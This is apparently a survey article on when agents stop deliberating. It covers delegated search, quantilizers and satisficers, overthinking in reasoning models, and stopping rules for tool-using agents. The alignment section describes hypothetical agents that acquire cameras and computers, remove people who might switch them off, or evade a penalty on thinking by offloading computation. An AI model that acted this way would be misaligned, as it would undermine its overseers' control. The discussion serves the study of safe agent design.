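A small example suggests how delegating a search can go wrong. Suppose each look lowers both the designer's and the agent's payoff by 1. One look in ten turns up a result worth 20 to the designer and 5 to the agent. Half of all looks turn up a result worth nothing to the designer and 4 to the agent, and the rest turn up nothing. With 50 options, a designer searching alone would wait for the valuable result and net about 10. An agent rewarded only for that result would gain an average of 0.5 per look but lose 1, so it wouldn't search. If the designer accepts either result, the agent searches but stops at whichever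 comes first. The valuable one comes first only one time in six, so the designer nets about 1.7.

Bechtel and colleagues find that a fixed fraction is possible again if the principal can decide in advance how to split the cost of each look. In this example, a designer who took on slightly more than 1.5 of the total cost of 2 could insist on the valuable result. The agent would then find the search worthwhile, and the designer would net about 5.

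The results also assume that the agent can't lie about what it found and that the principal keeps to the announced rule. Both may be easier to arrange with software than with people. A software designer can also change the agent's objective, which most of these models don't allow. In the earlier search, a penalty of 0.015 per look would restore the threshold of 0.8. But the designer has to know that the agent gives the wrong weight to each look, and how large the error is.

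### Goals with no natural end

In the examples so far, the agent misjudges how much deliberation is worth but eventually stops. Researchers in *AI alignment*, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also consider agents with no reason to stop. One example is a courier whose only goal is to deliver one parcel. If the courier maximizes expected utility, it maximizes the *probability* that it has delivered the parcel. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the courier may have misread the address or its memory of the delivery may be faulty.

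Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the parcel went astray, and each check lets the courier find and correct half of the remaining errors. After ten checks the chance is about one in 100,000, and an eleventh would halve it again. If checking has no downside, the value of computation is always positive. The courier might also go beyond thinking and acquire cameras to watch the parcel or more computers to analyse the pictures. Limiting the goal to one parcel doesn't prevent this, because the courier is trying to become more certain that the one parcel arrived.

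Even a small loss from each check is enough to end the checking. If each check takes away 0.0001 of the value of a delivery, the sixth gains 0.00016 and is worth making, while the seventh gains 0.00008 and is not. Any real agent also has other uses for its time. Even a check that takes nothing away has no value if its result couldn't change what the courier does. The argument therefore applies only to agents that lose almost nothing by deliberating and have enough ways of acting that some check could still change what they do. That might include a very capable machine with a single task, but not a courier with forty more parcels to deliver.

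However, the penalty has to cover the right things, since a penalty on computing time discourages an agent from running more checks but not from buying cameras. Even for an agent with a modest target, the surest way to reach it may be to remove anything that could interfere, including people who might switch it off.

### Satisficers that become maximizers

The designer could instead tell the courier to stop once delivery is 95 per cent certain, but Stuart Armstrong has argued that such a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, may turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose the courier could rewrite its own program to maximize the chance of delivery, and that doing so would make delivery 99.9 per cent likely. This plan meets the 95 per cent standard, so the rule allows it. The plan may also be easy to find, since it works for almost any goal and leaves the details to the rewritten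 program.

But the rule doesn't favour that plan either. A satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds, and if driving down Fifth Avenue is 97 per cent likely to succeed, it will probably find that first. The danger is greater when few ordinary plans meet the standard. It also grows with the number of decisions, because a satisficer can become a maximizer at any of them and a maximizer has no reason to change back.

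An online post, *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, reaches a similar difficulty from the opposite starting point, a maximizer that is penalized for each strategy it evaluates. As in the search through 50 options, the agent does best by settling for a good strategy, though it is still maximizing overall. The post suggests this approach as a way to make powerful agents less extreme. Designers can already build simple versions by training a neural network to decide when it has computed enough and penalizing it for the time it uses.

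The agent might evade the penalty on thinking by having another computer do its thinking. The post's author argues that while the penalty applies, the agent takes the first good-enough action it finds, and if most of those are harmless, it probably won't find the evasion. A rough penalty might therefore partly protect itself. But once an agent escapes the penalty, nothing limits its thinking and it maximizes without restraint. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent at each step, the cumulative chance is 63 per cent after 100 steps and 95 per cent after 300. A partial escape is also dangerous, since a weaker penalty makes a complete escape easier to find, so behaviour could change suddenly. The author calls the argument exploratory and doesn't expect a straightforward version to work.

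### Quantilizers

A different proposal limits how far an agent searches for unusual actions. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the *quantilizer*, devised by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. She was concerned with utility functions that leave out something people care about. For example, an agent told only to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

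A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the routes human couriers take. It ranks these by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, giving each the same relative chance as in the base distribution. With q = 0.1 it picks from the best tenth. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm that the utility function ignores,

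average harm from the quantilizer ≤ (average harm from the base distribution)/q.

If human couriers do £1 of damage per trip on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most £10 per trip on average. With q = 0.01 it finds better routes, but the limit rises to £100. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, only that it is small on average in the base distribution.

The courier could do this by drawing routes at random from the base distribution and taking the first that ranks in the top tenth. This is the search with a threshold of 0.9, which takes ten looks on average. In general, the average number of looks is 1/q, the same factor that multiplies the harm. A fixed budget of n looks gives a similar guarantee, because the chosen route is one of n draws and can't do more harm on average than all n together. Stopping early therefore limits unforeseen harm even when looking uses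 no resources, provided the options come from a safe source.

Suppose one route in a thousand crosses a crowded square, and the utility function ranks that route first because it counts only travel time. A courier that takes the first route it draws will cross the square once in a thousand trips. The quantilizer will cross it once in a hundred, and a courier that takes the best of 50 draws will cross it about once in twenty. A courier that compares every route will cross it every time.

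Leaving out the very best-ranked routes as well might exclude the square altogether. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, a question-and-answer page on quantilizers, says this should make them safer, but that proving it would need many extra assumptions. It also describes quantilizers as closer to mathematics than to engineering, since no practical system can calculate the expected utility of every possible action. Random draws avoid the full calculation, but the courier still needs to know roughly where the top tenth begins. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group.

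The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. For a task that no person has done, there may be no record of safe behaviour to use. Applying the method separately to each step of a plan also weakens the guarantee sharply. If a disaster takes five unusual steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance in the base distribution, people will cause it once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth at every step could cause it every time, if those steps rank highest. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this, but the agent then can't respond to what happens along the way.

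Some researchers object to relying on a utility function at all. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* treats quantilization as one of several "soft" methods that still depend on a utility function, and explores agents with no objective to maximize.

A quantilizer also leaves the most important choice about stopping to its designer, who has to set q in advance. If the agent chose q using the same utility function, it would choose the smallest value available, because reducing q never lowers expected utility. The agent would then in effect be a maximizer.

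## Stopping in language models that reason before they answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers train *reasoning models* to write out their working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The trace ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of thinking.

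At each step, the model can produce the end marker or any other token. If the end marker has a 2 per cent chance at each paragraph break, the trace runs for 50 paragraphs on average, and two runs on the same question can differ widely in length. Training adjusted these probabilities, but nobody wrote a stopping condition, so the developer has to run the model to find out when it stops. By the test proposed at the beginning, this is discretion, although the model may not be estimating the value of further computation.

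Neural networks that learn when to stop are older than reasoning models. Adaptive Computation Time (2016) and PonderNet (2021) trained networks to choose how many steps of computation to use on each input.

### Routing, budgets, early exit and training

In *routing*, a program examines the question before the model starts and decides whether the model should reason at all. One such program, ThinkSwitcher, predicts how accurate the model would be with and without reasoning, and turns reasoning on if the difference exceeds a threshold.

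With a fixed budget, the software inserts the end marker if the trace reaches the token cap, and the model has to answer from an unfinished trace. Researchers call this a *forced answer*. The cap can be the same for every question, or a program such as Predictive Scheduling can set one for each question in advance.

*Early exit* ends a model's reasoning based on a signal measured while the model reasons. At the end of each step in the trace, ThinkBrake compares the probability of the end marker with that of the most likely other token, and ends the trace if the two are close enough. Other methods make the model give a trial answer at intervals and stop the reasoning once several answers in a row are the same. The designer chooses the signal and the threshold beforehand, so early exit is usually a stopping rule, like quiescence search in chess.

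The designer can also train the model to end its traces sooner. The model still decides when to stop, but training changes the probability of the end marker and of everything the model writes before it.

Some developers give users part of this control. According to *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), some models have an adjustable thinking budget. Others have an effort setting, which Wang and colleagues set to "high" for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. An effort setting influences how much a model chooses to reason but doesn't set a token limit.

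### What a fixed budget loses

Wang and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the budget for seven reasoning models and five sets of multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and general knowledge. They recorded complete traces and then worked out what would have happened under each budget. If a trace finished within the budget, they kept its answer; otherwise, they forced one.

| Cap on reasoning tokens | Accuracy (%) | Cost (% of uncapped run) |
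|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 22.2 |
| 1,500 | 71.7 | 38.3 |
| 4,000 | 75.0 | 57.7 |
| 8,000 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| 16,000 | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| 32,000 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| None | 76.9 | 100 |

This is a performance profile with diminishing returns. The first 500 tokens add 12 points of accuracy, while doubling the cap from 16,000 to 32,000 adds 0.4. Accuracy levels off but doesn't clearly fall, so these averages are little evidence that long reasoning harms accuracy.

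The averages don't show how much the effect of a cap varies between subjects. A cap of 1,500 tokens lowers accuracy only from 95.1 to 94.1 per cent on one set of medical questions, but from 88.3 to 72.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. A designer who chose the cap by testing it on the medical questions would greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy on the science questions.

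A forced answer may also understate what the model has worked out. At the same cap, Wang and colleagues gave roughly the last 1,000 tokens of each unfinished trace to Jev, a separate model that picks one of the listed options without writing any reasoning. Jev's accuracy was 75.8 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for forced answers. Part of this advantage comes from Jev's own knowledge, since without a trace it answered 68.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 53.4 per cent for the reasoning models. But the comparison shows that the quality of the "answer so far" depends on the method used to extract it. The measurements in the rest of this section all rely on such answers.

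### Reasoning after the peak

*Overthinking* is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, or that makes the answer worse. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model produced 16 reasoning traces for each of 963 questions, or 92,448 traces in all.

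The researchers divided each trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens. At the end of each step, they cut the trace, inserted the end marker and had the model answer 16 times. The share of correct answers at each cut gave an accuracy curve for each trace. They then found where the curve first reached its maximum, and measured how many tokens came after that point and how far accuracy had fallen by the end of the trace.

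On average, 64.3 per cent of the thinking tokens came after this first peak, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower than at the peak. The figures differ a lot between the four groups of questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Questions | Accuracy of full reasoning (%) | Tokens after the peak (%) | Accuracy lost after the peak (points) |
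|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 67.2 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 94.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.2 | 61.4 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1 | 59.9 | 12.4 |
| Average | 71.8 | 64.3 | 9.0 |

The models wasted the largest share of their tokens on MATH-500, where they lost the least accuracy. Long traces and wrong answers are therefore different problems, and fixing one may do little to fix the other. Later in the traces, most steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, decreases became more common relative to increases.

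The peak also came at different places in different traces. For two traces by the same model on the same question, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average. A budget chosen from the question alone can't be adjusted for this variation.

Guan and colleagues then asked how well each kind of control could do with perfect foresight. They imagined a program given every accuracy they measured and a limited number of tokens to use across all the questions. For routing, it chooses between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question. For fixed budgets, it chooses one cap per question for all 16 traces. For early exit, it chooses a stopping point for each trace separately. Full reasoning has an accuracy of 72.3 per cent, estimated from the repeated answers at the end of each trace.

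| Control with perfect foresight | Highest accuracy (%) | Tokens needed to match full reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | about 73 | 71.4 |
| Fixed budgets | about 76 | 35.0 |
| Early exit | about 81 | 14.2 |

The order of the three rows holds by construction. A cap of zero or a very large cap does the same as routing, so a program that sets caps can copy any routing decision, and a program that stops each trace separately can copy any cap. With perfect foresight, extra choices can never make the result worse, so the experiment could only show the size of the gaps. The 81 per cent figure isn't an independent finding either. With no limit on tokens, the program stops every trace at its peak, so its accuracy is the 72.3 per cent of full reasoning plus the 9.03 points lost after the peak.

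Having more choices also gives a method more chances to choose badly if it can't foresee the results. Guan and colleagues adapted one published method of each kind to their test (ThinkSwitcher, Predictive Scheduling and ThinkBrake). All three fell short of what their kind of control could achieve in theory. The comparison doesn't count the computation the methods use to produce their predictions and signals.

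### The answer now and the answer later

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, reach a much less dramatic conclusion. They compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The *commitment*, π, is the probability that the model would answer correctly if the software stopped it now. The *verdict*, Φ, is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping now changes expected accuracy by

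π − Φ.

If each further token subtracts λ from the value of the answer, and the model is expected to write K more tokens, the value of continuing is

Φ − π − λK.

This is the value of computation from earlier, applied to the whole remaining trace. Suppose a model would be right 88 per cent of the time if it answered now and 90 per cent if it finished its reasoning, which would take another 3,000 tokens. At a penalty of 0.00001 per token, continuing would raise its expected accuracy by 0.02 but incur a penalty of 0.03, so the model should stop even though finishing would make it more likely to be right.

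Many researchers train programs to predict from an unfinished trace whether the final answer will be right. Such a program estimates only Φ, the chance that the final answer will be right, which isn't enough to decide when to stop. Two traces might each have a 50 per cent chance of ending in the right answer, while the answer available now has a 75 per cent chance of being right in the first and a 25 per cent chance in the second. The model should stop in the first case and continue in the second.

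Watching how Φ changes doesn't help, because an accurate forecast of the final result already includes any damage that further reasoning is likely to do. The forecast therefore has no predictable tendency to rise or fall, and it can stay constant while the current answer gets worse.

To measure the gap directly, Zhou, Rong and Lin took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and forced it to answer after every 512 tokens of reasoning on MATH-500. In 379 traces, at least one forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens was correct. They returned to the point of the first correct answer in each of these traces and let the model continue from there four times. On average, 3.6 per cent of the continuations ended with a wrong answer (95 per cent interval 2.2 to 5.2).

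The losses were concentrated at a few points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, new continuations kept the correct one only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent elsewhere. This suggests that the errors stem from particular problems rather than random lapses, which would be spread more evenly.

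In another test, the researchers inserted a false correction into 90 traces that had reached the right answer. It claimed there had been an earlier mistake and gave a wrong result. The model was right only 32 per cent of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, but 94 per cent of the time when it continued reasoning, almost the same as without the interruption. An early-exit rule that accepted the model's answer right after the insertion would often have returned an error that further reasoning usually corrected.

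### Curves that fall without any answer getting worse

Researchers often plot accuracy against reasoning length and find that accuracy declines for long traces. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75 to 50 per cent, although no answer has changed. Models tend to finish easy questions early, so the questions left at long lengths are harder.

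Zhou, Rong and Lin separate this effect from real changes in the answers. When the length increases from T to T′,

change in accuracy = change within the traces that reach T′ + change caused by the traces that finish before T′.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of finished traces lowered the average by 16.8. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the continuing traces improved by 20.0 points and the departures lowered the average by 24.4. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models and on a harder set of problems, except that the newest model's accuracy among unfinished traces rose. When they allowed 16,384 tokens, the continuing traces still seemed to improve, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a decline.

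The researchers also calculated what perfect stopping could achieve. A program given the right answers, which stopped each trace at its best checkpoint, raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 per cent for the smaller model and from 77.5 to 80.0 per cent for the larger one, with 39 per cent fewer tokens in both cases. The samples contained only 110 and 80 traces, so each gain amounts to two more correct answers, and the uncertainty intervals for both gains reach zero. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. A rule that stopped when successive answers agreed used 42 per cent fewer tokens but lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points.

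### Why the measurements disagree

Perfect stopping gains an average of 9.0 points in Guan and colleagues' experiments and about 2 in those of Zhou, Rong and Lin, mostly because the two teams used different questions. The science questions in GPQA-Diamond and the programming questions in LiveCodeBench account for 7.4 of Guan and colleagues' 9.0 points, and Zhou, Rong and Lin tested neither subject. On MATH-500, which both teams used, Guan and colleagues found an average gain of 1.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model that both teams tested, they found a gain of 2.8 points, close to the 2.5 that Zhou, Rong and Lin report for the harder MATH-500 problems.

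Hard questions alone don't seem to explain the larger losses. Zhou, Rong and Lin used olympiad problems that the smaller model got right less than half the time, and found that only 3.8 per cent of traces reached a correct answer and then lost it.

Differences between the models probably don't explain the gap either. In Guan and colleagues' results, losses shrank with size within one model family, from 13.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 9.5 at 14 billion and 8.9 at 32 billion. Zhou, Rong and Lin used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so if size were the main reason, they should have found larger losses. All the models in both studies are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

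Some of the 9 points come from picking the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent at each of 20 places in a trace, so that further reasoning does not change accuracy. With 16 answers at each place, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 73 per cent on average, by luck alone. Accuracy at the end will still be 50 per cent on average, so accuracy will appear to have fallen by 23 points.

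This bias is largest when the model is unsure of its answer. If the true chance of a correct answer is 98 per cent throughout, the apparent loss is at most 2 points, because no score can exceed 100. That may be one reason the measured loss is small on MATH-500 and large on GPQA-Diamond, where an average trace has about 22 measured points and a random guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time.

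The bias also favours early exit over fixed budgets. Early exit selects the best of many scores, each based on 16 answers. The score for a fixed budget averages over all 16 traces, or 256 answers, so its random error is about a quarter as large. So part of the difference between 76 and 81 per cent may be luck.

Guan and colleagues checked how their results depended on the number of answers at each point. The average loss after the peak was 11.07, 9.87, 9.34 and 9.03 points with 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers. These losses lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers gives a loss of about 7 points. This rough extrapolation suggests that noise explains some, but not most, of the measured loss.

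Even an exact measurement of the peak would overstate what a stopping rule could gain, because it uses hindsight. Suppose a trace starts with an even chance of a correct answer, and further reasoning makes the answer either certainly right or certainly wrong, equally often. Average accuracy stays at 50 per cent if the program continues. But the peak is 100 per cent in half the traces and 50 per cent in the other half, or 75 per cent on average. To gain the extra 25 points, a program would have to know in advance which traces would end up wrong, and without any such foresight it would gain nothing.

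Zhou, Rong and Lin's perfect stopping also uses hindsight, but it has only one answer to choose from every 512 tokens, up to a limit of 4,096, so it has far fewer chances to select a lucky one. Their loss of 3.6 per cent is better evidence about the effect of continuing, because they chose the starting points without looking at how the traces ended. Even so, that loss would be hard to recover with an actual rule, which has to work without information about which answers are correct. If the rule also stops traces with wrong answers, it prevents the model from correcting them.

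The evidence that stopping early saves tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Both teams found that models often keep reasoning long after they could have given an equally good answer. The number of tokens a practical rule can save without losing accuracy depends on the questions, and a rule tuned on school mathematics may do badly on science or code.

### Verbose and harmful overthinking

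Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish *verbose* overthinking, where a model reaches a correct answer and keeps that answer as it continues reasoning, from *harmful* overthinking, where it continues past a correct answer and ends with a wrong one. They mainly tested models that reason about images. They made each model answer after every line of its reasoning trace and recorded when the correct answer first appeared.

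Stopping at that moment would raise the accuracy of Qwen3, a text-only model, from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent on GPQA and from 58.3 to 91.7 per cent on AIME 2025. But this method counts a question as solved if any forced answer in the trace is right, so lucky guesses can inflate the gains. A model guessing at random among four options at each of ten points would be right at least once 94 per cent of the time, and Qwen3's traces had over 100 lines on GPQA and over 370 on AIME. Guan and colleagues, who averaged 16 answers at each point, found that accuracy on AIME questions fell by only 4.9 points after its peak.

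Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the whole explanation. If it were, harmful overthinking should be more common in multiple-choice questions, where guesses often succeed. They found a rate of 24 per cent when the model wrote its own answer and 11 per cent when it chose from a list. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different questions, but it counts against random guessing as the main cause. A correct number could still appear in the trace as one of several candidates before there is any good reason to prefer it.

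They also tested an early-exit rule on the image questions. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five lines cut the average trace from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but it lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. Harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent because the rule sometimes stopped the model after it had abandoned a correct answer and before it could return to one. Waiting only two lines shortened traces further and gave an accuracy of 63.2 per cent.

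To find out what went wrong in the harmful cases, Caldarella and colleagues had another model label 4,842 of them. The tested models misread the image on a second look or changed their conclusion without a good reason more often than they made arithmetic mistakes. Arithmetic mistakes were not the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) make models think longer than they otherwise would to see whether this lowers accuracy. Their method, *budget forcing*, adds the word "Wait" whenever a model tries to end its reasoning early, and inserts the end marker once the reasoning reaches the required length. For a 32-billion-parameter model on 60 AIME problems, accuracy rose to 55.8 per cent at 12,000 tokens and then fell to 54.9 per cent at 16,000. Every problem stays in the average, so the decline can't come from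 easy problems finishing first. But a drop of 0.9 percentage points on 60 problems is only about half a problem, and the model might have stopped before its accuracy fell if budget forcing hadn't kept it going.

The researchers answer this last objection with 312 traces in which the model passed 8,000 tokens without being made to. Accuracy was 52.1 per cent for traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3 per cent for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But the two groups contain different traces, so the longer ones may come from harder problems, the effect that Zhou, Rong and Lin describe.

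Their individual cases are more convincing evidence that the harm is sometimes real. The team read 80 traces in which the answer changed from right to wrong, and in 54 of them the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a correct answer. In one counting problem, it reached the correct total of 220, began to double-check, wrote that it might have counted some cases twice, and changed its answer to 198. The best length also depended on difficulty. On MATH-500, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest, so no single budget would suit them all.

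### Searching for a better place to stop

A model may already contain information about when to stop that ordinary sampling doesn't use. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* by exploring several traces at once. At each step, their search extends every unfinished trace with several likely tokens and keeps the traces with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of the model's confidence in the whole trace. It returns the first trace that reaches the end marker.

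On 100 MATH-500 problems, ordinary sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model was right 84 per cent of the time and used 3,126 thinking tokens on average. The search, which kept four traces at a time, was right 92 per cent of the time, and the traces it returned averaged 2,213 thinking tokens. When the researchers ranked traces by the probability of the latest token alone, the search stopped too soon, with traces averaging 1,712 thinking tokens and accuracy falling to 79 per cent.

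In the wider searches that used the average over the whole trace, the end marker tended to rank first as soon as it appeared among the candidates. Ordinary sampling can miss these endings because the marker may have a fairly low probability as the next token even when the completed trace has a high average. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop.

That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. The search selects a different trace rather than ending an ordinary one earlier, and the selected trace may be shorter because the model found a more direct solution. The results show that short, correct traces exist and that the model's own probabilities help to find them, but not that a model halfway through a single long trace has a reliable signal that it should stop. The search also has to generate several traces to return one, so the length of the returned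 trace understates the computation.

Huang and colleagues used the search to train models to answer with a single ordinary trace. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. The researchers replaced two of every eight attempts with traces from their search. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the full MATH-500 set rose from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent, and its average response shrank from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. The same training without the search gave 92.0 per cent and 3,219 tokens, so the search accounted for most of the reduction in length.

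Other training methods shorten responses but lower accuracy. One, AdaptThink, reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on MATH-500 from 4,882 tokens to 2,563 and its accuracy from 83.2 to 80.4 per cent. With Huang and colleagues' method, the same model averaged 2,915 tokens and its accuracy rose to 84.8 per cent.

The gain in accuracy largely disappeared in the strongest model they trained, Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2025, its average response shrank from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, while its accuracy fell from 67.3 to 66.6 per cent. A designer who wanted faster answers would probably accept the small loss of accuracy, but this result gives little reason to expect that teaching a capable model to stop sooner will also make it more accurate.

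## Stopping in agents that use tools

A language model that only reasons gets no new information about the world. If it can also search documents or run programs, its next step might provide some, so it is harder to tell when the model should stop.

An agent that uses tools works in a loop. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, called a *thought*, and then a *tool call*, such as a search query. The ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop can end when the model gives its answer instead of calling another tool, which is discretion, or when the harness stops running tool calls, which is usually a stopping rule.

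Later steps use more computation than earlier ones because the harness normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model reasoning about a single coding question.

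### Step and cost limits

The simplest limit is a cap on steps or tool calls. A harness that just cuts the agent off at the cap may get no answer, so many designs warn the agent first. The research agent in *W&D* (2026) gets a countdown, and when its turns run out, a final message makes it answer with the information it has. The tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) lists the calls used and remaining for each tool after every step.

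The designer also has to decide what to count, because an agent that keeps to a budget of steps could easily exceed a budget of tool calls. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes prompts for both kinds of budget. Under the step budget, a block of code counts as one step however many calls it contains, so the prompt advises the agent to put several calls in each block. Under the call budget, even looking up a tool's documentation counts as a call, so the prompt advises against looking anything up twice.

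A harness can also leave the model very little to decide. The one in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the agent through a fixed sequence, such as loading data, checking it, calculating and writing a report. It allows one tool at each stage and a limited number of retries. This design suits tasks whose steps the designer can list in advance.

Foster distinguishes such limits from *budgets* that an agent reasons about and weighs against the value of its goal. An agent running short could then simplify its approach or ask for more resources instead of failing abruptly. But this works only if the agent acts sensibly on what it knows about its own progress.

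### A search tool that fails on purpose

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, broke agents' search tool to test whether the agents do this. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, each of which depends on two facts from Wikipedia. For each question, an agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held those facts, and take up to eight actions, including giving its answer.

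When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph that belonged to a different question. Depending on the run, it never failed, always failed, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result onwards. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss questions it could have answered, while one that never gave up would use all its actions on a broken tool.

The team tested seven agents: four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, and Search-R1, a model trained to use search. To record how an agent rated a result without influencing its next action, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent for one word, "useful" or "useless".

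Every agent whose judgments were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. All except Search-R1 and the smallest open model also recognized a paragraph with a needed fact as useful at least 77 per cent of the time when they first found it, so they were not simply calling everything useless.

Yet five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions after making five "useless" judgments in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgments in a row on 284 questions and, without intervention, used up all its actions on 282 of them. When the harness made it answer after the fifth judgment, it got 114 right.

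Searching further would still make sense if the agents expected it to improve their results. To check this, the team asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered now. Only one overestimated the value of continuing. The other two often kept searching even when their own estimates favoured answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured doing so.

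Nor did continuing pay. After five useless results, Qwen3-8B was right 14.9 per cent of the time if it answered at once and 1.3 per cent if it carried on, which took about 2.5 more calls. If each call subtracts 0.05, the value of continuing is

0.013 − 0.149 − 2.5 × 0.05 ≈ −0.26.

It is negative even if calls are free. But this result depends on how the team designed the failures, since no tool in this comparison recovered after failing five times in a row.

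### Stopping by evidence or by the clock

An agent that answers more often after five useless results than after two may be responding to the evidence or only to the number of steps it has taken. Zhang and colleagues' first measure compared long runs of failures with short ones. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, whatever the results, scored 0.50 on it.

They therefore compared decisions made at the same step. Suppose an agent has received five results. In history A it judged all five useless, while in history B it judged the second useful and the rest useless. The measure is

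Δ = P(answer | A) − P(answer | B),

pooled over decisions after three to six results. An agent that stops by the clock is equally likely to answer in both histories, so its Δ is zero. If it stops because useless results have piled up, Δ is positive. A negative Δ means that it answers more often when it has found something useful earlier, which can be perfectly reasonable.

In simulation, an agent that always answers after exactly five useless results in a row scores about 0.38 rather than 1, because after three or four such results it continues in both histories.

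On their own, the four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of an earlier useful result from the effect of useless ones. For the three smaller models, each further useless judgment *lowered* the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

The original prompt mentioned neither the eight-action limit nor the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The agents might have stopped sensibly if they had known more, so the team tried several additions:

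- *Permission* to answer from the model's own knowledge.
- A *budget*, which added the eight-action limit, a count of the actions left and a warning that unanswered questions count as wrong.
- A *price*, which added to the budget a deduction of 0.05 points per call, with 1 point for a correct answer.
- A *stated rule*, which combined permission with an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row.
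- A *running count* of the agent's own "useless" judgments.
- An *enforced rule*, under which the harness left the agent no action except answering once it had made five such judgments in a row.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns of failure, with Δ in brackets.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 19.2 (−0.11) | 26.3 (−0.02) | 44.8 (−0.06) | 50.9 (−0.07) |
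| Permission | 21.3 (−0.16) | 26.9 (−0.19) | 42.3 (−0.32) | 51.7 (0.01) |
| Budget | 32.8 (−0.18) | 31.2 (−0.10) | 46.4 (−0.20) | 58.1 (0.00) |
| Price | 32.6 (−0.18) | 31.7 (−0.17) | 45.8 (−0.19) | 57.5 (0.09) |
| Stated rule | 20.6 (−0.31) | 26.7 (0.09) | 43.9 (−0.18) | 52.6 (0.08) |
| Running count | 36.0 (−0.24) | 26.6 (−0.14) | 42.6 (−0.15) | not tested |
| Enforced rule | 23.7 (0.33) | 32.8 (0.37) | 47.4 (0.33) | 57.2 (0.33) |
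| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5 (0.21) | 33.7 (0.27) | 47.8 (0.20) | 57.8 (0.19) |

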